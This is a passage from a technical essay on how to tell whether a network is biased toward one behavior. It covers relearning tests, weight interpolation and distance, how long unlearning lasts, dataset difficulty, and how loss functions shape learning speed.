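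The most direct remedy is to train a reference model in the same way but without the trait, then teach it the trait. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) did this in *Source-Free Class Relearning* for image classifiers trained to forget one class. A good classifier has features that would help it learn almost any new class, so they subtracted the recovery score of a model that had never seen the class from the score of the model trained to forget it. Several forgetting methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the reference model showed.

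Without a reference model, even the direction of a relearning result can be misleading. *UNO* (2025) reports relearning tests on image generators trained to forget part of their data, alongside reference models retrained without that part. All the generators trained to forget CelebA face photographs recovered more than the reference, while all those trained to forget MNIST handwritten digits recovered less.

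*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, using speech recognition models trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. In one example, a model that switched from German to French soon scored no better on German than its decoder did without usable audio. Models relearned their lost first language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it learned it. General skill with related sounds could explain some of that advantage, but the advantage also held against models that had started with a different but related language. General transfer can still be large. The German-trained model, with no earlier training in French, reached 80% accuracy in French with 30% fewer steps than a model that began with French.

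Deeb and Roger avoid the need for a second model by testing on facts that the retraining doesn't cover. They trained Llama 3 8B to forget a set of facts that were unrelated to each other, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so correct answers on the test facts must come from knowledge that the model still held. For facts from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, with each of three forgetting methods.

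Random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning, were easier to remove. With two of the three removal methods, accuracy after retraining stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover. This is some evidence that pretraining embeds facts more firmly than fine-tuning does, but it comes from one set of fine-tuned facts. Failing to recover facts also doesn't prove that they were removed, because if a model stored each fact separately, retraining on some would not uncover the others.

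This method suits facts better than traits. Teaching a model to answer half of its prompts in English also teaches it to answer the other half in English, whether or not it did so before. For a trait, the reference model remains the better control, but it can be expensive to train. For a habit as common as answering in English, the reference model would have to be pretrained on text without English, which is practical only at a small scale.

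### Retained structure without a stronger prior

Even with a good reference, fast relearning shows only that structure survived, not that the network is biased toward the behavior. In the grammar experiment, pretraining used the kept and deleted rules equally often, and the rules to delete were chosen arbitrarily, so the pretrained model should have had no bias toward the deleted ones. After fine-tuning, it almost never used them. Yet at levels 2 to 4 it relearned them faster than an untrained network could learn them, because fine-tuning had left the structure from pretraining in place.

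Structure from pretraining can contribute to a pretrained model's prior strength. But relearning after training on B measures only what survived it. It also doesn't show whether the model would have chosen A over B before training on B.

In the original English and Spanish example, the English model needed 400 Spanish examples to switch, while the Spanish model needed only 50 English ones. If a matched Spanish model that was never trained on English would need 300 English examples, then retained English accounts for 250 of the 350 examples in the gap. Only the other 100 could reflect a preference built into the network, and a difference between the two datasets could explain those just as well.

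## What can the geometry of the weights add?

If a Spanish model quickly relearns English, its weights may have stayed close to those of the English model it came from. Researchers can check this without further training by comparing the two sets of weights. They usually measure the distance between the two sets (the square root of the summed squared differences) and the performance of networks whose weights lie on the straight line between them. These measurements help explain why some changes are easy to undo, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two behaviors is more deeply embedded.

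### The straight line between two models

Let θ_A be the weights of the A-model and θ_B those of the B-model. Linear interpolation mixes them weight by weight:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B,

where α runs from 0 at the A-model to 1 at the B-model. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of its two values. Each mixture is a network that an experimenter can run and test. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends:

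barrier = max_α Err(θ(α)) − ½[Err(θ_A) + Err(θ_B)].

If two image classifiers have errors of 8% and 10%, and the worst mixture has an error of 60%, the barrier is 51 percentage points. Models with a barrier close to zero have linear mode connectivity.

Frankle and colleagues tested how early in training a network's final state is settled. They copied an image classifier at different points in training, trained the two copies on the data in different random orders, and mixed their final weights. When they made the copies before any training, the worst mixtures did no better than guessing in every network but the smallest. When they waited until 3% of the way through training for a small classifier (ResNet-20), or 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50), the mixtures did about as well as the trained copies.

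Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that pretraining has a similar effect. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had no barrier between them. Such models share a basin, a region of low loss in which the straight line between most pairs of points also has low loss. Two classifiers trained from scratch had a barrier between them even if they started from the same random weights. They were also further apart than the fine-tuned ones. On clip-art images, the distance was 822, compared with 178 for the fine-tuned pair.

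Language models mostly follow this pattern. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, interpolated between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. For four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily from the tuned version to the pretrained one. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) also reports no sharp barriers between pretrained and further-trained language models. But the loss rose along the line by about 2.7 nats in Llama-3.2-1B, and by 6.7 to 7.8 nats for the coding and math versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had a second round of pretraining on specialized text. The short fine-tuning runs of a two-way test will probably leave both models in the same basin, but this is worth checking.

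Models whose weights are far apart can still behave alike. Wang shuffled the neurons inside one block of a Qwen model and rewired their connections to match, which left the block's output unchanged. The cosine similarity between the block's main weights and those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Fine-tuning doesn't shuffle neurons, so distances between copies of one model are easier to interpret than distances between unrelated models.

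### Swapping A and B

Like the distance, the barrier is the same in both directions. Exchanging the labels of the two ends turns α into 1 − α, which leaves the highest error along the line and the average error of the two ends unchanged. Neither the distance nor the barrier can therefore show the difference between directions that a two-way test measures.

Comparing the climb in error from each end doesn't show which behavior is harder to leave. In the example above, the climb is 52 points from one classifier and 50 from the other, but the 2-point difference is just the difference between the classifiers' own errors, which an experimenter could find without testing any mixtures.

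The picture of two valleys is also misleading about retraining, because swapping the data changes the loss. The English model has a high loss on Spanish answers, so it is no longer at a low point, and the route to the Spanish model may lead downhill all the way. Training also doesn't have to follow the straight line between the two models. A barrier on that line therefore doesn't necessarily slow the switch in either direction.

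It is also harder to choose what to measure along the line when the two models behave in opposite ways. The English model has a high loss on Spanish answers by design, so a barrier in the original sense has to be measured on data that both models handle well, such as ordinary text. A barrier on such data would show that the mixtures lose general competence, but not which language they tend to answer in.

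To show an asymmetry, a geometric measure must be able to take different values for the A-model and the B-model. One such measure is distance from the starting model, which may be larger for the A-model. But this distance also depends on how long each model trained and at what learning rate.

### Where the behavior flips

The path can be asymmetric, because behavior may change closer to one model than to the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mixtures answer in English up to α = 0.8 and in Spanish after that. The English model would have to move 80% of the way toward the Spanish one before its behavior changed, while the Spanish model would have to move only 20% of the way back. This looks like evidence that English is more deeply embedded.

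The simple Bayesian learner introduced earlier shows why it may not be. Suppose it starts with λ bits in favor of English, and each example carries one bit of evidence. It then favors English by λ + n_A bits after n_A English examples, or Spanish by n_B − λ bits after n_B Spanish ones. If the preference changes evenly along the line, it crosses zero at

α* = (λ + n_A) / (n_A + n_B).

Three invented cases show how the flip point depends on training:

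| Starting preference for English | English examples | Spanish examples | Flip point | Cost of English to Spanish | Cost of Spanish to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 160 examples | 40 examples |
| None | 400 | 100 | 0.8 | 400 examples | 100 examples |
| 60 bits | 300 | 300 | 0.6 | 360 examples | 240 examples |

In the first case, the flip point is at 0.8 because the starting model preferred English. In the second, it is at 0.8 only because the English model trained four times as long. The third case has the same starting preference as the first, but longer training on both sides has moved the flip point toward the middle. The learnability gap is 120 examples in both the first and third cases, so for this learner the gap is a steadier measure of the prior than the flip point. Finding the flip point takes less compute because it requires no retraining, but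 it gives only the ratio between the numbers of examples needed to switch in each direction.

Locating the starting model on the line would help because, in this simplified picture, the flip point is well beyond that model when there is a real preference and coincides with it when there is none. Here the starting model lies at n_A/(n_A + n_B), which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. In practice, the starting model is unlikely to lie exactly on the line between the two models trained from it, so an experimenter would have to use the nearest point on the line.

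In real networks, behavior often changes unevenly along the line. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, interpolated between language models and their unlearned versions, which had been trained to forget chosen data. For much of the way, the mixtures behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only past a threshold. The mixtures also stopped reciting the forgotten text before they stopped answering questions about its content, so tests of recitation and question answering would give different flip points for the same pair of models.

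Other pairs of models have no sharp flip. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes interpolation between two coding models trained by reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved stayed nearly constant along the line, while the failures shifted smoothly from programs that used too much time or memory to programs that gave wrong answers. When the change is this gradual, the flip point depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses.

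Even the choice of text to score can distort the loss measured along a path between two models. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a sharp rise in loss on the line between the weights of two math models trained by different methods. The researchers scored the bare answer immediately after the question, which penalizes a model that normally reasons at length first. One of the two models wrote much longer solutions than some of the others in the study, so part of the rise came from the measure. The researchers still believe that the models along the line really did fail.

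If the A-model and the B-model were trained with different settings, those settings alone could change the loss along the line between them. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) measured the loss along the line from a classifier's initial weights to its final ones while varying the data, the initialization and the optimizer settings. Pretraining removed barriers and improved test accuracy, but training on less data also removed or lowered barriers and made accuracy worse. Weight decay changed both the loss along the line and the accuracy, but the two changes were not correlated. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights a shorter distance, so these results may not fully apply to it.

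### Models that rely on different features

A barrier between two models can be evidence that they work in different ways. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding a small box to photographs, in a position that revealed the correct label. Classifiers trained with the box relied on it, while those trained on plain photographs ignored it. A curved path of low loss joined the two kinds of model, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered one model's neurons to match the other's.

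Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models are not linearly connected, even after such reordering, they must rely on different features of the input. They show this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and their experiments with larger classifiers agree with it. But they note that models relying on different features can sometimes be linearly connected, particularly if the features are about equally complex.

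Cheng and Amiri make the less secure inference when they compare unlearned models with models retrained without the forgotten data. They found a smooth line to the retrained model for only one unlearning method, NPO, and concluded that NPO works similarly to retraining. The barriers they found for most other methods are better evidence that those methods work differently from retraining. A barrier in a two-way test could likewise suggest that A and B depend on different machinery, but it wouldn't show which of them the network favors.

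Lubana and colleagues also examined whether ordinary fine-tuning removes an old feature. They trained classifiers on photographs of which 60% had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without it. For comparison, they developed connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new weights and pushes the model to represent images the same way with and without the box. The accuracies afterward were:

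| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the label | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Matching box, but a different photograph | 90.1% | 8.8% |

The two models perform almost equally well on photographs without a box. But when there is a box, the first model still follows it, even if the photograph shows something else. An experimenter who tested only plain photographs would wrongly conclude that this model had switched to recognizing objects. A large learning rate could break the reliance on the box and produce a barrier, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it can also damage useful features from pretraining.

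This persistence is only weak evidence that the model's reliance on the box was deeply embedded. The fine-tuning photographs contained no boxes, so training didn't penalize the model for using them, and even a shallow reliance could have survived. Photographs with the box in misleading positions would have tested this reliance directly. Training an English model on Spanish answers is closer to that test, because every example contradicts the old behavior.

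### Distance and resistance to relearning

Distance has predicted more successfully whether forgotten material comes back. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used several methods to make image classifiers forget 500 unusual photographs of airplanes, which reduced accuracy on them to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers only on the photographs they were supposed to remember. With some methods, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without those airplanes stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

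This switch used no examples of the forgotten material, so a two-way test that counts only examples of the target behavior would not count the training that brought the material back. The choice of photographs also mattered, because the retrained classifier was already almost perfect on typical airplanes and there was no loss of memory to detect.

The methods that failed had barely moved the weights, and interpolation between the original model and one of the failed models showed no barrier. More resistant methods had moved the weights further and created a barrier. Siddiqui and colleagues then tried to produce resistance deliberately. Adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the damage worked well, as did training the model to move away from its original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning created a larger barrier than the other methods but left the weights fairly close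 to the original, and it gave less resistance. Distance therefore predicted resistance better than the barrier did. The most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy, so the changes to the weights had also removed some useful ability.

Language models can also share a basin and still differ in how easily they return to an earlier behavior, so connectivity doesn't always predict resistance. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, trained models to forget hazardous knowledge using either all of the forget data or a random 5% of it. The resulting models were linearly connected and had forgotten about equally well. But in some cases, later fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as math problems, brought the knowledge back faster in the models trained on only 5% of the data.

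### Which weights moved

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (August 2026) also challenged the use of distance. They added random noise to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, moving it about as far from the original as their own unlearning method did. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original. Further training could restore very little because the noise had removed so little knowledge, and a measure based on distance would have wrongly counted this as resistance.

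Chen and colleagues proposed the forget-retain alignment score, which measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forgotten data. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j of a layer to output i, they define

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / x_j(retain) and R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(retain) / x_j(forget),

where x_j is the typical strength of input j on each kind of data (a small constant prevents division by zero). If an input is four times as strong on forgotten data as on retained data, F_ij is 4|W_ij| and R_ij is |W_ij|/4. With D as the squared change in each weight, the score is

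cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

A high score means the changes were concentrated in weights that the forgotten data uses heavily and the retained data uses little. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the strength of its input, so training on retained data will hardly move a weight whose input is rarely active on that data, and a change to it should last. This argument is weaker when the new training includes the forgotten data, because that data activates the same inputs again.

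Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested the score on training that mixed forgotten and retained data. They used 30 checkpoints whose general abilities had not collapsed. Excluding collapsed models matters because they recover little and can therefore look resistant, as *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also found. The rank correlation with the amount of forgotten material recovered was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for the alignment score. A good predictor of resistance should be high when recovery is low, so a strong negative correlation is the desired result. Without the checkpoints from Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74.

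The advantage seems to come mainly from separating two kinds of unlearning. Methods that delete selected weights scored far higher than dense methods, which change almost every weight slightly. The score was much less useful for comparing dense methods, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In their smaller Llama model, the average scores of four dense methods ranged only from 0.000 to 0.004, and higher scores went with more recovery of the forgotten material, not less. Distance didn't separate these methods well either. Two of them moved the weights by 0.75 and 0.77, but recovery was three times as large for the second.

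Even when the changed weights were well chosen, further training undid much of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured recovery on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how little of a forgotten passage must be given to the model before it can complete the rest. Their own method reduced the score to 0.062, but it rose to 0.752 after ten passes through the forgotten and retained data. A model that had never learned the passages reached 0.365 after the same training.

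*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most unlearning methods mainly change a model's internal representations along the directions in which they vary most. Relearning easily reverses those changes, while changes along directions with less variation last longer. In both studies, the location of a change helps to predict how long it will last.

For a two-way test, this suggests comparing the parts of the network that change when the A-model learns B with those that change when the B-model learns A. One switch may mostly alter weights that the other behavior seldom uses, which could make that switch harder to reverse. This difference could help explain a learnability gap, but it would not show that the starting model was already biased toward A, because the training method also affects which weights change.

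## Can the training data create the asymmetry?

A learnability gap can come entirely from the training data. If the Spanish answers in a two-way test are longer, more varied or more often wrong than the English ones, the English model may switch slowly for that reason alone. Some differences between datasets distort only the score, and a suitable subtraction removes them. Others slow the learning itself, and their effect is hard to tell apart from that of a prior.

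### The loss floor

Let p(y) be the probability of answer y in the training data and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. Adding and subtracting log p(y) splits the cross-entropy in two:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the excess loss, which is the KL divergence between the data and the model. A behavior with more varied text has higher entropy, so its minimum possible loss is higher.

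Suppose, with invented figures, that every question has two equally common English answers and eight equally common Spanish ones. Before the switch, each model gives the new answers a total probability of 1/16, divided equally among them. Afterward it gives them 1/2. In bits per answer:

| | Spanish model learning English | English model learning Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answers | 1 | 3 |
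| Loss before training | 5 | 7 |
| Loss after training | 2 | 4 |
| Excess loss before training | 4 | 4 |
| Excess loss after training | 1 | 1 |

The two models made identical progress, but the final raw loss is twice as high for Spanish. Over 100 answers, entropy alone would add 200 bits to the gap in code length. The same caution applies to the raw losses in Ji and colleagues' resistance experiment.

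Subtracting the entropy doesn't make the datasets equally easy to learn. A model that hasn't already learned the eight Spanish answers needs more examples just for each one to appear once.

### Length, style and errors

The length of the answers matters because a model may do most of the work of switching languages in the first few words. Once an answer has begun in Spanish, a model that knows Spanish will probably continue in it. Suppose the first token has 6 bits of excess loss and the rest have none. The average excess loss per token is then 0.3 bits for a 20-token answer and 0.1 bits for a 60-token one, although the model has the same thing to learn. Summing the loss over the whole answer removes the difference in this case, but it makes longer answers look harder to learn when the excess loss is spread evenly.

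Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found this kind of concentration at the start of a text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. To see what the models had learned, they had ChatGPT rewrite texts so that only the topic, the style or the facts changed, then compared the models' loss on the original and rewritten versions. The models' preference for the new topic and style was strongest in the first ten tokens and developed quickly, within 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. The models learned facts more slowly and at all positions in the text. Training less than 0.1% of the weights was enough for them to learn topic and style, but it limited how well they learned facts.

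In a two-way test of a style against a factual belief, the style would probably be easier to install. Zhang and Wu suggest two reasons: style is a simpler feature, and the model may already have seen it in pretraining. Only the second reason involves what the model learned earlier.

Errors in the data raise the loss floor and can make a threshold unreachable. If 10% of the "Spanish" answers are in English by mistake, a model that matches the data perfectly answers in Spanish 90% of the time, so it never reaches a 95% threshold, however long it trains. The errors also raise the loss floor by 0.47 bits per answer.

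### Conditional rules

A rule can be unconditional, such as "always answer in Spanish", or conditional, such as "answer in Spanish if the question is about food". *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) studied how networks learn conditional rules by training small transformers from random weights on made-up strings. Each base string had K possible targets, and a short selector indicated which was correct. A network that ignores the selector can only guess among the K targets, which gives a loss of log K.

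The loss fell to log K within a few hundred steps and stayed there, often for thousands of steps, before dropping sharply to almost zero. The networks had first learned the rule that ignored the selector. The length of this plateau depended on the size of the dataset but not on K. With 10,000 examples, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether each base string had 5 targets or 36, and with 20,000 it lasted about 3,950.

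Incorrect targets delayed learning further. The network needed 410,000 tokens of training with clean data, 640,000 when a tenth of the examples had random targets, and 6.55 million when a fifth did. Sahasrabudhe points out that the errors also made the selector less informative, so the added delay isn't due to noise alone.

A conditional rule may also be slow to learn because its examples are rare. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous one, mixed with sequences in which it depended on the previous three. The transformers learned the simpler dependence even from a small share of the data, but they needed more steps to learn the more complex one as its share shrank.

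The system prompt used in training can unintentionally make a behavior conditional. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. A behavior was more confined to its training prompt when that prompt put the model in an internal state far from its default one. The correlation between this distance and the narrowness of the behavior was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When a model had earlier been trained with no system prompt, behaviors it later learned under other prompts spread more widely.

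They measured how far a behavior spread rather than how fast the model learned it, but spread also affects how much training a switch appears to need. If the Spanish examples have an unusual system prompt and the English ones have none, the model may speak Spanish only with that prompt. A test without the prompt would then make Spanish seem hard to install.

### One mapping in two directions

Sahasrabudhe also reversed the task, so that the network had to give the base string when shown a target. Every target belonged to only one base string, so this direction had no ambiguity to resolve. It was still slower:

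| Targets per base string | Steps, base and selector to target | Steps, target to base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 2,650 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 5,400 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 9,500 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 7,600 | 13,050 | 1.7 |

The networks started from random weights, so earlier training could not have favored one direction. Sahasrabudhe attributes the difference to the structure of the task. In the faster direction, the examples fall into groups that share a base string, and the network can reuse the same mechanism for all of them. In the slower direction, it has to memorize each pair separately.

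Each figure comes from a single run, and the outputs were also longer in the slower direction, at six characters rather than four. Elsewhere in the paper, three runs of the faster direction with 36 targets took 10,867 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3,349. The 13,050 steps in the other direction could therefore be ordinary variation. The fourfold difference with five targets is harder to explain this way.

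### Text the model could have written itself

Training data are on-policy when the model being trained generates them and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. A two-way test can easily use on-policy data in one direction and off-policy data in the other. For example, an experimenter might sample the English answers from the starting model and have a stronger model translate them into Spanish, which would make the English data on-policy and the Spanish data off-policy.

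*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) found that models were more "familiar" with answers written by language models, including other models, than with answers written by people, meaning that they gave those answers a higher probability, as measured by perplexity. A Mistral model trained on 1,000 algebra problems solved 20.6% of the test problems when people had written the training solutions and 30.2% when GPT-4 had. Training on longer, more detailed GPT-4 solutions gave only 23.9%, so the benefit didn't come from extra detail.

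The source of the text can also change how much training a model needs. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, taught two Qwen vision models to reassemble pictures cut into nine shuffled tiles, a task on which both had started at zero. The training method was supervised fine-tuning throughout, and only the answers differed:

| Training answers | 3B model: steps | 3B model: solved | 7B model: steps | 7B model: solved |
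|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 200 | 53% | 400 | 80% |
| Reasoning the model produced during reinforcement learning | 2,670 | 70% | 3,000 | 81% |
| Reasoning written by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 70% | 4,100 | 78% |

These figures show how long each run lasted, not when the model first crossed a threshold, so they only roughly measure how much training a switch takes. Still, the larger model's runs differed in length by a factor of ten and reached about the same accuracy in all three cases.

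The choice of training text also affected how much the models forgot. The smaller model's score on a test of finding objects in pictures fell from 88.8% to 84.6% after training on reasoning from reinforcement learning, to 74.2% after GPT-4o's reasoning, and to 6.1% after answers without reasoning. In a two-way test, using text from different sources for the two behaviors could therefore make one look both easier to learn and less destructive of the other.

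One way to produce more familiar text is to show the model a demonstration and let it answer in its own words. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) did this with a task that required choosing the right software tool. With a demonstration in the prompt, the model solved every example, and its answers diverged from its original behavior by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

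Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit comes from the text itself. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates on-policy data from the training objective used with it, and finds that self-distillation can also make a model accumulate artifacts. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) favors an off-policy method.

### Transfer that depends on direction

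A model might learn something from the A data that helps with B, but nothing from the B data that helps with A. The A-model would then switch to B quickly and the B-model would switch to A slowly, even if the starting model had favored neither behavior.

Studies of fine-tuning have found such one-way effects. *A helps B while B hurts A* fine-tuned models on mixtures of eight kinds of exercise, all generated from the same neuroscience papers, and tested each model on a kind left out of its mixture. On Qwen3-32B, definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 percentage points more than an average source did. The effect of multi-hop questions on definitions was 1.2 points below that of an average source. The two directions clearly differed in 14 of 28 pairs on this model and 13 on a Mistral model, with opposite signs in three and four pairs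 respectively. But every mixture had 6,000 examples, so adding one kind of exercise displaced others, and a negative effect may mean only that the displaced examples were more useful.

*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) compared more distant subjects by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time. Training on code raised the model's score on math word problems from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on math lowered its coding score from 21.6% to 20.5%. Code also helped more with the word problems than arithmetic did, perhaps because the answers in the code dataset were closer to the right length.

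They also varied the balance of labels in a training set of product reviews, while keeping the task the same. When they raised the share of negative reviews from about 20% to 50%, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, but its accuracy at detecting toxic text rose from 39.1% to 50.1%.

Neither study measured transfer in bits, and this matters because of the code-length identity, which can be rearranged as

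L(B) − L(B|A) = L(A) − L(A|B).

The left side is the number of bits that training on A saves on B, and the right side is the number that training on B saves on A. The two must be equal for a learner that ignores the order of its data. One-way effects on accuracy don't necessarily contradict this, because the same change in loss can change accuracy on two tests by very different amounts.

### Measuring difficulty

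Experimenters could allow for the difficulty of each dataset if they had a way to measure it. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much an input reveals about an answer, doesn't measure this difficulty. Encrypted film reviews contain as much information about the reviewers' opinions as the originals, but a model can no longer use it.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore measure difficulty relative to a family of models, V. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach on the answers Y without seeing the inputs, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can reach with the inputs X. The usable information is

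I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

An experimenter can estimate a dataset's usable information by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the full data and another on the same answers with blank inputs, then subtracting the first copy's loss on held-out examples from the second's. More usable information means an easier dataset. For BERT, an older language model, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres held less usable information than a more uniform collection made for the same task. The same subtraction can score single examples, and some of the examples it scored as hardest had wrong labels.

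Usable information describes how well a model can eventually predict, not how much training it needs to do so. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* offers a way to separate the two. It distinguishes the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract, called epiplexity, from the part of the data that still looks random to that learner.

The researchers illustrated this by training language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a simple rule. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, improved steadily on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30. All three rules are deterministic, so the entropy of the correct answers is zero and the whole loss is excess loss. An ideal learner could remove all of it, but a real network may be unable to, as with rule 30.

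The order of the data also matters. When the same researchers trained models on chess games, models that had to predict the moves from the final board ended with a higher loss than models that saw the moves first. A learner with unlimited computing power would find the same total information in either order. The models trained on the harder order also learned more structure, so their higher loss didn't mean they had learned less.

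### Nuisance or prior?

If difficulty depends on the learner, it isn't obvious that an experimenter should try to remove it from a two-way test.

The case for removing the data's effect is that many features of a dataset have nothing to do with the trait. An experimenter can correct wrong labels, shorten answers or have one writer produce both datasets without changing the trait. If the learnability gap then disappears, it came from those particular examples. In the product review example, the extra complaints in the sample are no reason to think the model's grasp of sentiment changed. A good test therefore matches the two datasets on such features.

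The case against is that a Bayesian learner has no measure of difficulty separate from its prior, because data with a long code length are by definition data that the prior made unlikely. Sahasrabudhe's networks had no preference from earlier training, but their architecture could exploit shared structure. A lookup table that stored each pair separately would have gained nothing from that structure. On this view, the network's prior made one direction slower to learn.

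The problem is clearest with familiar text, because text is familiar to the starting model when the model assigns it a high probability. If an experimenter rewrote the Spanish answers until they were as probable under that model as the English ones, the comparison between the two datasets would be fairer, but the rewriting would also remove part of the preference for English that the test was supposed to measure.

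The right view depends on whether the feature can change without changing the trait. Correcting typing errors leaves the trait the same, so it makes sense to treat their effect as a nuisance. But a condition is part of a conditional rule, so the extra time a network needs to learn the condition should count as part of the prior for that rule.

Comparing different learners can help with cases in between. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that largely the same uniform sentence pairs were hard for several models, with correlations above 0.80. The correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, so difficulty on that task depended more on the model.

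Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. In the study of instruction mixtures, the effects of one kind of exercise on another correlated at 0.88 between Qwen and Mistral models, but at no more than 0.55 between the neuroscience papers and cancer abstracts. The study concludes that transfer is a property of the data. But both model families learned from large amounts of human text, so they may agree because pretraining gave them similar priors.

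Even a bias that appears in every network may come from the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study training, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistical patterns before complex ones. It warns that this may be because networks favor the most frequent patterns and simple patterns are more frequent in the data people collect. An experimenter could test this by making the complex pattern as frequent as the simple one and seeing whether the network still learns the simple one first.

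## Can the loss function, learning rate or stopping point create the asymmetry?

Switching a network from one behavior to another can take ten times as long as the reverse switch, even if the examples are perfectly matched and the network favors neither behavior. This can happen when one model is more confident than the other when the swap happens. The loss function determines how much that difference in confidence affects the result, and the learning rate and stopping point can change the result further.

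### A learner with no preference

The effect of confidence is easiest to see in a learner that has only two possible replies, A and B, and one adjustable number z. It gives reply B with probability

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The number z is the logit of B, the natural logarithm of its odds. At z = 0 both replies are equally likely, and swapping the labels only changes the sign of z, so nothing in the learner favors either reply.

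Suppose we train it toward B in many small steps, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. With cross-entropy the loss is −log σ(z), and gradient descent gives

dz/dt = 1 − σ(z).

In reinforcement learning, we would give a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A. The standard method, policy gradient, follows the gradient of the average reward, which here is σ(z). This gives

dz/dt = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

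The extra factor σ(z) is the current probability of the behavior we want. If B has a probability of 1%, learning starts 100 times more slowly than with cross-entropy. The same factor appears in real networks. *RL2ML* (2026) notes that the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so cross-entropy weights a prompt with success probability p by 1/p, while ordinary reinforcement learning weights every prompt by 1.

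Solving the two equations gives the time needed to get from a starting logit z₀ to even odds:

- Cross-entropy: 1 − z₀ − e^(z₀)
- Policy gradient: e^(−z₀) − e^(z₀) − 2z₀

Suppose the A-model gives reply A 99% of the time and the B-model gives reply B 88% of the time. The logit of the new target is then −4.6 for the A-model and −2 for the B-model.

| Loss | Threshold | A-model to B | B-model to A | Ratio |
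|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Policy gradient | 50% | 108.7 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 90% | 15.8 | 13.1 | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient | 90% | 122.0 | 24.5 | 5.0 |

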